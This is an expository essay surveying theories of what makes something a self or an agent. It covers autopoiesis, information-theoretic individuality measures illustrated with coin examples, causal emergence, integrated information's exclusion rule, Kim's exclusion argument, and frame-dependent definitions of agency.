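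Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, describes a minimal example, a computer simulation he published with Maturana and Uribe in 1974. Particles move at random on a grid. Catalysts turn particles of raw material into links, the links join into chains, and each link eventually decays. Raw material passes easily through a chain, links hardly ever do, and catalysts never do. Sometimes a chain closes into a loop with a catalyst inside. The catalyst keeps making links, and most of them stay trapped inside the loop. When part of the loop decays, one of these spare links can fill the gap, so the loop can outlast every link it started with.

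This definition is largely independent of material. Maturana and Varela say that components need the properties that let them interact in the right way, but that their other properties "are irrelevant and can be any". The definition doesn't require reproduction either. Varela argues that something must have an identity before it can reproduce, so reproduction can't give it one.

But the definition still refers to components, and we can't apply it without knowing what they are and what produces them. In the simulation, the programmers decided which particles were catalysts and which were links. The choice is harder for a firm, which hires its employees and doesn't produce them. It isn't autopoietic if its components are people, but it might be if its components are decisions, since each decision leads to others. On this view, a self can be made of anything, but we can't define it without saying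 what counts as a part.

The boundary is also less settled than it appears in the simulation. In *The necessity of extended autopoiesis*, Virgo (2019) argues that the network is distinct from the body and extends beyond it. A beaver's dam, for example, helps keep the beaver alive, so it could belong to the network even though it is outside the beaver's skin. Maturana and Varela similarly hold that if a machine's output affects its input through the environment, we are really describing a larger machine that includes that part of the environment. A network may therefore extend beyond the membrane it produces.

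### Individuals as carriers of information

In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) try to define individuals without reference to membranes, reproduction or production. They suspect that a membrane is only one way of holding together, and not what makes something an individual. Most workers in many ant colonies never reproduce, and the ants are physically separate, yet the colony persists and adapts. A virus also persists and adapts, although it needs a host cell's machinery to copy itself. Krakauer and colleagues imagine visitors to another planet who need to find individuals without knowing in advance what life there is like.

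"The Information Theory of Individuality" proposes that an individual is a collection of things that carries information about itself from its past into its future. Individuality in this sense can be a matter of degree and can occur at any level of description, and one individual can contain others.

To measure it, they divide the variables in a description into a system $S$ and an environment $E$, and write $S'$ for the system's next state. Together, the present system and environment carry this much information about $S'$:

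$$I(S,E{:}S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid S,E)$$

We can split this total by subtracting $H(S' \mid S)$ and adding it back:

$$\begin{aligned}
I(S,E{:}S') &= \big[H(S') - H(S' \mid S)\big] + \big[H(S' \mid S) - H(S' \mid S,E)\big] \\
&= I(S'{:}S) + I(S'{:}E \mid S)
\end{aligned}$$

This gives the system credit for everything that its own present state predicts, and gives the environment credit only for what it adds. If we use $H(S' \mid E)$ instead, the environment gets credit first:

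$$I(S,E{:}S') = I(S'{:}E) + I(S'{:}S \mid E)$$

Krakauer and colleagues use three of these four terms:

- $A^* = I(S'{:}S)$, which they call *organismal individuality*, is what the system's present state reveals about its next state.
- $A = I(S'{:}S \mid E)$, or *colonial individuality*, is what the system's present state reveals to someone who already knows the environment. They associate it with microbes, which they think share little information with their surroundings and regulate themselves through continual interaction with them.
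- $nC = I(S'{:}E \mid S)$, or *environmental determination*, is what the environment reveals to someone who already knows the system. If it is zero, the system is "informationally closed".

### Four coins

Suppose the system is a coin in a box and the environment is a coin on the table outside. The coin in the box is equally likely to start as heads or tails. What happens next depends on which of four rules we choose:

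- *Untouched:* someone tosses the table coin every minute, but nobody touches the coin in the box.
- *Copying:* someone tosses the table coin every minute and then sets the coin in the box to match it.
- *Scrambled:* someone tosses the table coin every minute and turns over the coin in the box if the toss is heads.
- *Tethered:* someone tossed the table coin once, long ago, and has left it alone since. Every minute, they set the coin in the box to match it.

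| Coin in the box | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ | $I(S'{:}E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Scrambled | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tethered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 1 bit in every row, whether we add $A^*$ to $nC$ or $A$ to $I(S'{:}E)$. All the measures agree on the untouched coin, which keeps its own bit, and the copying coin, which gets a new bit from outside every minute.

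The scrambled coin's present face doesn't help us predict its next one, because there is an even chance that someone will turn it over. But if we have seen the toss, we can predict the next face exactly from the present one. Logicians call the rule that combines the toss and the present face XOR, or "exclusive or". We can predict the tethered coin's next face perfectly from its present one alone, but the present face adds no information if we can see the table coin.

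Krakauer and colleagues also divide the total more finely, into information that only the system has, information that only the environment has, information that both have, and information available only from the two together. $A^*$ and $A$ both include what only the system has. $A^*$ adds what both have, while $A$ adds what is available only from the two together. Researchers disagree about how to calculate these amounts in general, but for the four coins there is only one possible answer if no amount can be negative. The untouched coin's bit belongs only to the system, the copying coin's only to the environment, and the tethered coin's to both. The scrambled coin's bit is available only from the two together.

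Krakauer and colleagues treat information shared by a system and its environment as a sign of adaptation, since a well-adapted organism already carries information about its surroundings. One of their models contains a softer version of the tethered coin, in which the environment keeps its state with a probability of about 0.98 at each step. If the system copies the environment with the same reliability, $A^*$ is about 0.7 bits, $A$ is 0 and $nC$ is about 0.17. If the environment is random instead, $A^*$ drops to 0 and $nC$ rises to 0.87. Krakauer and colleagues describe the difference as information that the system has internalised.

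Like Critch's measures, these give zero for anything that is the same in every possible history, such as a coin glued to show heads.

### Association and cause

The tethered coin has an $A^*$ of 1, but it has no effect on its own next state. If we turn it over, it matches the table coin again within a minute. Similarly, we can predict the shape of a statue's shadow at noon tomorrow well from its shape at noon today, but only because the statue is still there.

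The philosopher Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, objects that $A^*$ measures only an association between a system's earlier and later states. He argues that if individuals carry information through time, their earlier states should help to cause their later ones. Something that the environment passively rebuilds at each step is not an individual in his sense. He also rejects $nC$ as a measure of individuality, because it concerns the environment's effect on the system. A low $nC$ doesn't show that there is an individual either. A coin that flips at random, independently of its surroundings and its present face, has an $nC$ of 0, but its $A$ and $A^*$ are also 0.

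Bourrat's replacement is

$$\hat{A} = I(S'{:}\hat{S})$$

where the hat means that we set the system's present state by intervention instead of observing it. We have to choose how often to set each state. Bourrat allows us to set them all equally often, as often as they naturally occur, or within some normal range. If we set heads and tails equally often, the untouched coin scores 1 bit, and the copying, scrambled and tethered coins all score 0.

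$A$ also gives the tethered coin a score of 0, but it can't replace interventions. Suppose that nobody touches the coin in the box and that someone keeps setting the table coin to match it. The coin in the box now keeps its own face, and the table coin follows. The two coins still always agree, as in the tethered case, so $A^*$, $A$ and $nC$ are again 1, 0 and 0. No calculation from observed frequencies can distinguish the two cases, because the frequencies are identical. We can distinguish them by turning over the coin in the box. It stays turned over in the new case, so $\hat{A}$ is 1, but not in the tethered case, where $\hat{A}$ is 0. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, had already made this kind of point with two variables that hold the same bit and a third that copies one of them. The conditional mutual information is zero, although a full bit flows from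 the variable being copied.

Bourrat holds that $\hat{A}$ and $A$ are equal in Krakauer and colleagues' model, which has just a system and an environment. He thinks they differ in more complicated models, such as those where a system affects itself through its surroundings within a single time step. For example, a person might write a reminder and act on it later, and holding the reminder fixed would hide the person's influence on their own later action. But $\hat{A}$ and $A$ can differ even in the simple model, as with the scrambled coin, where $A$ is 1 and $\hat{A}$ is 0. They differ because $A$ measures the information separately for each result of the toss and then takes the average, while $\hat{A}$ averages over the tosses first, which leaves heads and tails equally likely next whichever face we set.

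Ay, one of Krakauer's co-authors, proposed a different repair in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2021). Ay's method keeps the total and the way of splitting it, but ignores differences between states that have no effect on the outcome. The rule for the tethered coin is the same whichever face the coin shows, so the method treats the two faces as one. It then assigns the bit to the environment, where the bit came from, instead of to the system.

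### Should the scrambled coin score zero?

If we turn over the scrambled coin, its next face will be the opposite of what it would have been, whichever way the toss lands, so its present state always affects its next state. Ay and Polani's measure lets us hold another variable fixed while we intervene, and if we hold the toss fixed, the scrambled coin scores 1 bit.

So a score of 0 is misleading if we want to measure causal influence, as Bourrat did. It is a better answer if we want to know whether the coin carries information about itself into the future. After an hour, we can learn nothing about the coin's starting face from its present face without a record of all 60 tosses, just as we can't read an encrypted message without the key. If somebody keeps that record, the information is in the coin and the record together, which suggests that the individual includes the record.

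*Autonomy* (2008), an earlier paper by three of Krakauer's co-authors and Jürgen Jost, concludes that in cases like this we can't attribute causation to either the system or the environment alone. Ay's repair doesn't change that, because the scrambled coin's bit goes to whichever of the two we credit second.

A high $A$ alone doesn't show whether a system is regulating itself or being scrambled. Krakauer and colleagues count a high $A$ as a sign of colonial individuality, which seems reasonable for microbes that respond to their surroundings to stay alive. But the scrambled coin has the highest $A$ possible for one bit, and its surroundings only destroy what it carries. In an earlier paper with the same title, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) suggested a different measure for colonies, $A^* - A$, which they expected to be high when a system and its environment work closely together.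 For the scrambled coin it is −1, the lowest value possible for one bit.

### Why the largest system wins

To find an individual's boundary, we would like to try different ways of dividing the world into system and environment and see which scores best. Krakauer and colleagues found a problem with this. If we move some variables from the environment to the system, $A$ and $A^*$ can rise or stay the same, but they never fall. Write $D$ for the variables we move, $D'$ for their next state and $R$ for what remains of the environment. The new scores are

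$$\begin{aligned}
A^*_{\text{new}} &= A^* + I(D'{:}S \mid S') + I(S',D'{:}D \mid S) \\
A_{\text{new}} &= A + I(S'{:}D \mid R) + I(D'{:}S,D \mid R,S')
\end{aligned}$$

None of the added terms can be negative, because mutual information never is.

An untouched coin in Oslo has an $A^*$ of 1 bit. If we count it and an untouched coin in Lima as one system, the score is 2 bits. A thousand such coins score 1,000 bits, so by this measure the best individual is everything. Bourrat's measure has the same problem in this case, since setting both coins gives 2 bits. Looking for a low $nC$ doesn't help either. It can rise or fall as we enlarge the system, but it is zero once the system includes everything, because no environment is left to influence it.

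Enlarging a system can even produce individuality. The copying coin has an $A^*$ of 0 by itself but 1 together with the table coin, because the result of each toss remains in the system for one more minute as the copying coin's next face.

Krakauer and colleagues say that finding precise boundaries would require a penalty on size, but they don't specify one. The simplest would be a fixed penalty for each variable. A penalty of 0.1 bits per coin would exclude coins that someone tosses every minute and that affect nothing else, since they add nothing to the score. But the untouched coins in Oslo and Lima would score 0.9 bits each and 1.8 together, so we would still merge them. A penalty above 1 bit would exclude both. No fixed penalty would identify them as two separate individuals, which is the answer we want.

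Bourrat divides $\hat{A}$ by the system's entropy when he compares individuals of different sizes. Each coin then scores 1 and so does the pair, so the result favours neither. Very simple systems can also get a perfect score, so he suggests considering only systems whose entropy is above some threshold. He acknowledges that his measure can't distinguish an organism from half an organism, and he tentatively suggests looking for individuals only at the coarsest description where $\hat{A}$ is highest.

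In 2014, Krakauer and colleagues proposed enlarging the system until doing so no longer improves our predictions. They argue that including an animal's metabolism helps us predict what the animal will do, but including another animal's limbs probably doesn't. This is plausible if we keep predicting the same animal. However, their formulas measure how well we can predict the whole enlarged system, including the extra limbs, which have a predictable future of their own. We could fix this by using $I(S'{:}S,D)$, which measures only how well we can predict the original system. The coin in Lima would then add nothing, because it doesn't help us predict the coin in Oslo. But we would have to choose the core of the individual before starting the search, just as we have to choose an inside before finding its Markov blanket.

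We could also require the whole to carry more information than its parts carry separately in total, which is similar to Biehl's test for patterns. The coins in Oslo and Lima fail because they carry 1 bit each and 2 bits together. Now suppose that two coins lie side by side, and every minute someone sets each coin to the face the other had. Either coin by itself has an $A^*$ of 0, since its next face comes from the other coin. Together they have an $A^*$ of 2 bits, so the pair passes.

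### Variables, time steps and copies

When the two coins exchange faces each minute, neither keeps its own face, but the pair keeps both bits of information. Calculating how much information is kept doesn't depend on what the coins are made of, so we could use the same method for a cell, an ant colony or a firm. Krakauer and colleagues also allow both the ants and the colony to be individuals, whereas some theories hold that an agent exists at only one level.

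The result depends on the time step. If we look at the exchanging coins every two minutes instead of every minute, each has its own face back, so each has an $A^*$ of 1 and the pair carries nothing extra. If a single coin that is otherwise untouched has a 1 percent chance of being flipped each minute, its $A^*$ is 0.92 bits over a minute, about 0.06 over an hour and almost zero over a day. Over a thousandth of a second, nearly any collection of objects would have an $A^*$ close to its maximum, because hardly anything has time to change.

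A definition of the self can still depend on material through the choice of variables. A person's present state predicts their state in ten years well if we describe them by their native language and the shape of their face, but poorly if we describe them by which atoms are in their body. Krakauer and colleagues say they haven't shown how to find the best variables, but they hope the search for individuals will reveal which variables and time steps to use. This would require solving the enlargement problem, because otherwise adding more variables will never count against a description.

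Even with good variables, a high score doesn't show that something is alive or acts. A rock's shape, for example, persists well. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that living individuals also need a way to correct errors, such as the processes that keep an animal's temperature steady. This brings back part of what autopoiesis was meant to explain, without requiring the system to produce its own components.

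Autopoiesis also has an advantage for picking out one particular thing. A mother and daughter are two autopoietic networks, however much information they share. Krakauer and colleagues apply their measure both to an organism at two times and to a parent and its offspring, because information can pass from the earlier state to the later one in either case. Measuring information alone therefore doesn't distinguish survival from copying. If we photocopy a letter perfectly and burn the original, the photocopy carries as much information about the original text as the letter did.

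## Is there one level at which an agent really exists?

An ant and its colony can both count as individuals on Krakauer and colleagues' measure. Some researchers reject this, holding that a system has only one correct level, so either the ants or the colony would be real individuals, but not both. Others accept agents at many levels at once. A third group holds that only the lowest level of physics causes anything, which would make ants and colonies little more than convenient descriptions.

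### Can a coarser description carry more causal information?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed a way to score levels against one another. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, starts with a table that gives the probability of each next state for each present state. He then assumes that someone sets the system to every present state equally often. The *effective information* is the entropy of the table's average row minus the average entropy of its rows:

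$$EI = H\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)$$

where $n$ is the number of states and $p_i$ is row $i$. The score is high if each state leads reliably to one next state and different states lead to different ones.

Hoel's example has eight states, but four are enough. Each of states 1 to 3 leads at random to one of those three, and state 4 always leads to itself.

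| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average row is 1/4 in every column, so its entropy is 2 bits. The first three rows have an entropy of 1.58 bits each and the last has zero, so the average entropy of the rows is 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 0.81 bits.

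Suppose we now merge states 1 to 3 into a single state A, and call state 4 B. Each state always leads to itself. The average of the two rows is half and half, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and each row alone has zero entropy. The coarse description therefore scores 1 bit, 0.19 more than the detailed one. Hoel calls a gain like this *causal emergence*.

Most ways of merging states don't raise the score. Pairing state 1 with state 4 and state 2 with state 3 also gives two states, but the score falls to 0.08 bits. The right grouping can raise the score a lot. If 999 states lead to one another at random and one leads to itself, the detailed description scores about 0.01 bits, while the coarse one that merges the 999 still scores 1 bit.

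Hoel compares this to sending messages over a noisy line, where a code that uses only easily distinguished signals gets more information through. Merging states can also help without noise. In a network of six perfectly reliable AND gates, many states lead to the same next state, and merging them raises the score from 2.43 to 3 bits.

### Where does the extra information come from?

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Aaronson attributes the gain in score from grouping the four states into A and B to the rule that every state is set equally often. Setting the four states equally often puts the system in state 4 a quarter of the time, while setting A and B equally often puts it there half the time. The two scores therefore come from different experiments.

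If we keep the first experiment and merge the states afterwards, A occurs three quarters of the time and the coarse description scores 0.81 bits, the same as the detailed one. If we instead use state 4 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time, both descriptions score 1 bit. The coarse description can never score higher than the detailed one on the same experiment, because the exact state determines the merged one.

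In reply, Hoel argues that each level needs its own experiment. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) say that we find out what a light switch does by comparing up with down, not by counting its atoms. People do test switches this way, and some choice about how to intervene is unavoidable. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) notes that every measure it compares requires a decision about how often to make each intervention. But that decision depends on what an experimenter can do or wants to know. *Causal Geometry* (2020) makes this explicit by looking for the model that best matches a system's behaviour to the interventions available. Two experimenters with different equipment could then find different best levels for the same system.

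Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object in *Causal Emergence* that coarse interventions can also be ambiguous. Suppose state 3 has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to state 4. The merged description still scores higher, at 0.89 bits to 0.73, but "put the system in A" no longer describes one intervention, because the chance of moving to B is zero from states 1 and 2 and 1 in 10 from state 3. The coarse table gives the average, 1 in 30, which isn't true of any of the three. Demski had a similar worry about making the grasshopper's location dark.

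In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) doubts that the score measures an increase in causation. Anyone who puts the system in A has to put it in state 1, 2 or 3, so every intervention at the coarse level is also one at the detailed level. He thinks a higher score means that we have found a better description for predicting and explaining. He compares such descriptions to what Daniel Dennett called "real patterns", regularities that a higher-level description captures more efficiently. This seems right for the four-state system, since merging states changes only our table. The choice of level still isn't arbitrary, because some descriptions are objectively more efficient than others.

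### Sharing the credit between levels

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, changes both the score and what he does with it. The new score leaves out the number of states:

$$CP = \text{determinism} - \text{degeneracy}$$

Determinism is 1 if each state has only one possible next state, and degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same next state. When every state is set equally often, $CP$ equals the effective information divided by its maximum, $\log_2 n$. The detailed four-state description then scores 0.41 and the coarse one scores 1.

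Hoel also no longer looks for a single best level. He follows a path from the finest description to the coarsest and credits each level with what it adds to the score. In the four-state system, merging states 1 and 2 raises the score from 0.41 to 0.58, and merging state 3 with them raises it to 1. The finest level therefore gets 0.41 of the credit, the intermediate one 0.17 and the coarsest 0.42. His earlier theory could exclude the finest level, which he now considers counterintuitive.

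The revision no longer depends on setting every state equally often. If A occurs three quarters of the time, as Aaronson wanted, the coarse description scores 0.81 and the detailed one scores 0.41. Both descriptions carry 0.81 bits, and the coarse score is higher only because we divide by 1 bit for two states and by 2 bits for four. The new score therefore measures how fully a description uses its states, which fits Dewhurst's reading better than the claim that coarse levels have extra causal power.

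Leaving out the number of states also has a drawback. In 2016, Hoel argued that a dimmer with 256 settings involves more causal information than a light switch, 8 bits against 1. Both get 1 on the new score. Hoel allows researchers to include the number of states again if they need to choose a single level, but then they have to decide how much weight to give it.

Jansma and Hoel extend the method to every possible grouping of states. One of their examples has five states: a source state that the system leaves and never returns to, two states that it cycles between, and two end states. There are 52 ways to group them, and only five add anything to the score. The grouping into source, cycle and end states adds the most. They use results like this to argue that some levels are privileged and that the finest level is not the only one that matters.

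However, all these calculations compare descriptions of a complete system, so they can't be used to find where an agent ends and its environment begins.

### Why only one entity may exist at a time

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed to explain consciousness, is an attempt to find the boundary and the level together. *Integrated information* measures how much a set of elements influences itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. To calculate it, one finds the way of cutting the set into parts that makes the least difference and measures that difference. The untouched coins in Oslo and Lima score zero as a pair because cutting them apart changes nothing.

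Under the exclusion rule in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), if several candidate sets overlap, only the one with the most integrated information counts as an entity. Entities can coexist only if they don't overlap. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) sums up the principle as "what exists is what exists the most". According to *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), the same comparison also determines how to divide the set into components, how long a time step to use and which states to distinguish.

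*Only what exists can cause* (2022) justifies this by arguing that an element can contribute its causal power to only one entity. A whole therefore can't coexist with its subsets, larger sets that contain it, or sets that partly overlap it. This would solve Unger's puzzle about the billions of overlapping thinkers in his chair, because at most one of them would exist.

But it has a strange consequence for people in tightly coupled groups. To use invented numbers, suppose two people's brains each score 10 and the pair, connected only by conversation, scores 1. Both people are entities and the pair isn't. Now suppose implants connect the two brains more closely, until the pair scores 9.9 and then 10.1. The pair then becomes the entity and neither person is one, even if each brain works almost exactly as it did a moment before. The same would apply to any group with more integrated information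 than its members. Ordinary firms and families are probably too loosely connected for this.

The exclusion rule comes from the claim that each experience has definite contents, no more and no less. Barrett and colleagues call this a reasonable assumption, though not one that is obvious from introspection. Even if it is true of consciousness, it doesn't obviously apply to agency. A committee can decide to buy a building while each member decides how to vote, and there is no clear reason why both kinds of decision can't be real.

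### A simulated agent and the causes of its actions

*A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis, Massari and colleagues, 2020) applies an earlier version of the theory to a simulated agent that catches falling blocks. The blocks fall diagonally, one at a time. The agent should catch blocks 3 or 6 units wide and avoid those 4 or 5 units wide, and it does so 97.7 percent of the time. It has two sensors that detect a block overhead and two motors that move it left or right.

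At the coarse level, the agent consists of seven elements: the two sensors, the two motors, and three internal elements, A, B and C, which are all connected to one another. At the fine level, it consists of 72 logic gates. Each coarse element except the sensors is a group of 10 to 17 gates. The state of the group's output gate at every fourth step counts as the element's state, and the coarse description leaves out everything else in the group.

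The 43 gates that make up A, B and C had an integrated information of only 0.032 because the least damaging cut affected just two of them. The same cut did more damage at the coarse level of A, B and C, where integrated information was higher. Since the gates work perfectly, the increase didn't come from averaging out noise.

They also looked for what caused the agent to move left, which requires the left motor to be on and the right motor off. At the level of gates, each motor's output has its own cause one step earlier. The left output is on because both its inputs were on, and the right output is off because one of its inputs was off. Nothing at this level causes the combination, since the two output gates share no inputs. At the coarse level, the combination does have its own cause, which is the joint state of one sensor, A and C.

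This result depends partly on the time step. One step at the coarse level covers four steps of the gates, and the chains of causes behind the two motors meet further back in time. When Albantakis and colleagues traced the gates' causes back through the trial, the output gates of A, B and C were bottlenecks. A fine-level analysis covering four steps at once might therefore also find a joint cause. Still, the study shows that "what caused this action?" can have different answers at different levels, even though the gates alone are enough to predict every movement.

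The analysis doesn't show that the coarse agent is the one entity that the exclusion rule allows. The researchers note that they couldn't check every set of gates and every way of grouping them, so a smaller set or an intermediate level might score higher. Their boundary also technically puts the sensors and motors in the environment, though most people would count them as the agent's body. This is because signals flow only one way, from the sensors to A, B and C, and from these to the motors, and a system connected like this has no integrated information as a whole.

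### Boundaries within boundaries

Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Multiscale integration*, argue that no single boundary is privileged. They use Markov blankets to describe systems within systems, so that a cell, a brain, a whole animal and a group could each have a boundary. The most relevant boundary, they say, depends on the level we are describing and on what we want to explain. They present this as a compromise between philosophers who think the mind is inside the head and those who think it extends into the body and the world.

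This view avoids the problem of the two people with implants. As their brains become more closely connected, the boundary around the pair becomes more useful for explaining what they do, and the boundary around each person becomes less useful. Nobody stops existing when one boundary becomes more useful than the other. The view also agrees with Simon's picture of nearly decomposable systems, in which small units make up larger ones.

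The view allows too many boundaries. Half a cell also has a Markov blanket, and choosing a boundary by "what we want to explain" could justify almost any boundary if the question is unusual enough. Hoel's revised method could help because it counts only levels that add something to the others, but it would also need to compare boundaries, and so far it compares only descriptions.

Ramstead and colleagues call their approach a "multiscale ontology", which suggests they think all the nested systems exist and our interests only determine which one is relevant.

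### Does only the lowest level do any work?

The best-known argument against higher-level causes comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, whose views, as Raatikainen (2018) notes, much of the recent literature on mental causation discusses. The *causal exclusion argument* (which is separate from the exclusion rule above) concerns mental states that depend on the brain but are supposed to be something more than brain states. Suppose that someone is thirsty and reaches for a glass:

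1. The thirst depends on the state of the brain, so it can't change unless something physical changes.
2. The movement of the arm has a physical cause that is sufficient to produce it.
3. Apart from rare coincidences, as when two bullets hit the same target at once, an event with one sufficient cause doesn't have a second, separate one.
4. Therefore, unless the thirst is identical to the physical cause, it does nothing to move the arm.

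The argument seems to apply to more than minds. Brain states depend on molecules, and molecules on particles, so causal power would appear to "drain away" to the lowest level, a phrase Hoel takes from the debate. Neurons and ants would then have no more causal power than thirst does.

Interventionists reply by questioning what "cause" means. They say one thing causes another if changing the first, in a suitable way, would change the second. Suppose that a lamp is on whenever the four-state system is in A, and that the system is now in state 2. Moving it to state 3 leaves the lamp on, and moving it to state 4 turns the lamp off. The lamp depends only on whether the system is in A. Being in state 2 is one way of being in A, so the coarse state and the exact state aren't competing causes like the two bullets.

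In this example, A fits the effect better than state 2 does. Philosophers call this fit *proportionality* and disagree about its importance. In *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, James Woodward agrees with Peter Menzies that interventionism helps with Kim's problem, but disagrees about the role of proportionality in defining causation. If a cause must be proportional to its effect, only A turns the lamp on; otherwise, both A and state 2 do.

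The reply works if causes are things that make a difference. Someone who thinks a cause must produce its effect through its own power can accept everything about the lamp and still say that only the particles produce anything. As Dewhurst argues, interventionism is mainly an account of causal explanation, and it may not be able to show that higher levels have new powers.

But believing that the lowest level fixes everything doesn't require denying higher-level causes. Aaronson, a reductionist, holds that the laws governing the particles in his nose determine what it does, and also that he scratched it because it itched. He rejects the idea that the second fact poses a problem for physics. On this milder view, agents are real and have effects, although nothing about them is independent of the particles.

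### What calculation can settle

Once we have the transition table, the variables and a rule for how often to set each state, we can calculate which description scores highest. For example, *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) compares the integrated information of two unreliable AND gates with that of a single unit made by merging them. Which is higher depends on how reliable the gates are, and we could measure that. We could also calculate whether some smaller set of the simulated agent's 43 gates scores higher than the whole. That question has a definite answer, though finding it could mean checking nearly nine trillion sets, even before we consider different ways of grouping the gates.

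That answer is definite only for a fixed version of the measure. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) notes that the score of part of a system depends on a convention for treating the units outside that part. The obstacle is greater for actual brains. Barrett and colleagues argue that the theory's measure of the amount of consciousness isn't well defined for real physical systems, and report that nobody has computed it for one. Researchers have computed only proxies. We therefore can't yet check whether any real group has more integrated information than its members.

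Even a perfect calculation of integrated information wouldn't settle whether to accept the exclusion rule. If a colony had more integrated information than any of its ants, a follower of the rule would conclude that the ants aren't entities, while Ramstead and colleagues could accept the same number and still count both the colony and the ants. Aaronson and Hoel can likewise agree on every figure for the four-state system and still disagree about whether the two levels need the same experiment, because that depends on what the comparison is for. Calculation is even less able to settle the dispute between Kim and the interventionists, because both sides expect the same movements of the arm and the same behaviour from the particles in it.

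## Can a self be defined without an observer?

To calculate integrated or effective information, someone must first choose the variables. If whether something is an agent always depends on choices like this, agents may not exist independently of the people who describe them.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that it does always depend on such choices. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

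1. A system is an agent only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal.
2. Nobody can judge whether a system meets any of these conditions without first making a further choice.
3. Each of these choices is arbitrary.
4. Therefore, whether a system is an agent is relative to a set of choices, which they call a reference frame.

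The conditions come largely from a definition that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde published in 2009. Abel and colleagues expect the argument to work for other definitions too.

### The support for each premise

The physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick illustrates how an agent's boundary can shift. Someone who crosses a dark room by tapping with a stick feels the floor through it, so the stick seems to be part of the person. When the same person lays the stick on a table to measure it, it is an object like any other. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that moving a processing step from the agent to the environment can change which behaviour counts as best.

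The second condition separates a bird flapping its wings from a wall falling under a wrecking ball. To make this distinction exact, Abel and colleagues use the definition in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse chooses between a square on its left and one on its right, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse counts as an agent because it would switch to the left if an experimenter started putting the cheese mostly there and the mouse learned this. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would not change if the pipe were wider.

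Whether a thermostat is an agent by this definition depends on what the causal model includes. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

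Goals are the easiest condition to meet. A rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing observers that it is a rock, and its behaviour doesn't rule out either. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, since every action is then equally good. To separate real goals from empty ones, we need a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or asking whether a goal helps us predict what the system will do.

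Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A program with a fixed rule adapts in the sense that it does different things when it gets different inputs, but not in the sense that its response to the same input can change.

### Where a description stops

The physicist Carlo Rovelli reaches a similar view with a different argument. *Agency in Physics* (Rovelli, 2020) defines an agent as "the system whose physical links are neglected in a given account". A person can compress a gas by pushing a piston, and wind can compress air by pushing it down a mountainside. In the paper, both the person and the wind are agents for somebody who studies only the gas, because the description leaves out what made them push.

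This definition of an agent covers even a meteorite that hits the Moon, so Rovelli distinguishes several kinds. A computer that controls a door is an *internal agent*, because we could reconstruct how it decides. A person who decides whether to open the door is an *independent agent*, because their internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. By that definition, a person could stop being an independent agent because brain scanners improved, even if nothing about the person changed.

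However, Rovelli doesn't think that agency is only a matter of description. If an independent agent picks one of eight doors, the choice produces 3 bits of information that anyone can read from the doors afterwards, and Rovelli argues that entropy must rise by more than that. The model behind this argument contains only a warm body and a cooler world made of many parts. Now and then the body touches one part and warms it, and the part stays warm long enough to show which one was touched. If the body and the world had the same temperature, no such choice could occur. Which variables count as large-scale depends on the description, but once we have chosen them, whether entropy rises enough is a physical question. The condition is weak, though, since a hot stone that occasionally rolls against one of several cold stones would meet it.

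### Does "relative" mean "arbitrary"?

Calling a choice arbitrary can mean that the system doesn't settle it, or that there is no reason to prefer one option to another. The stick, the thermostat and the rock show that systems don't settle these choices, but not that all the options are equally good. Abel and colleagues treat the choice of frame as an open problem and suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide it.

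Kenton and colleagues give an example in which the number of agents depends on which variables the model includes, but not every diagram is correct. In a common design for learning programs, a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring and an "actor" uses those estimates to pick an action. If the model includes the critic's estimates, their method finds two agents, an actor that seeks high estimates and a critic that seeks accurate ones. If the model includes only the action, its result and the reward, the method finds one agent, which seeks reward. Both descriptions are accurate. A diagram in which the critic is an agent and the actor is a mere mechanism would be wrong, because it implies that the program isn't trying to influence the reward. Experiments on the program would expose the mistake.

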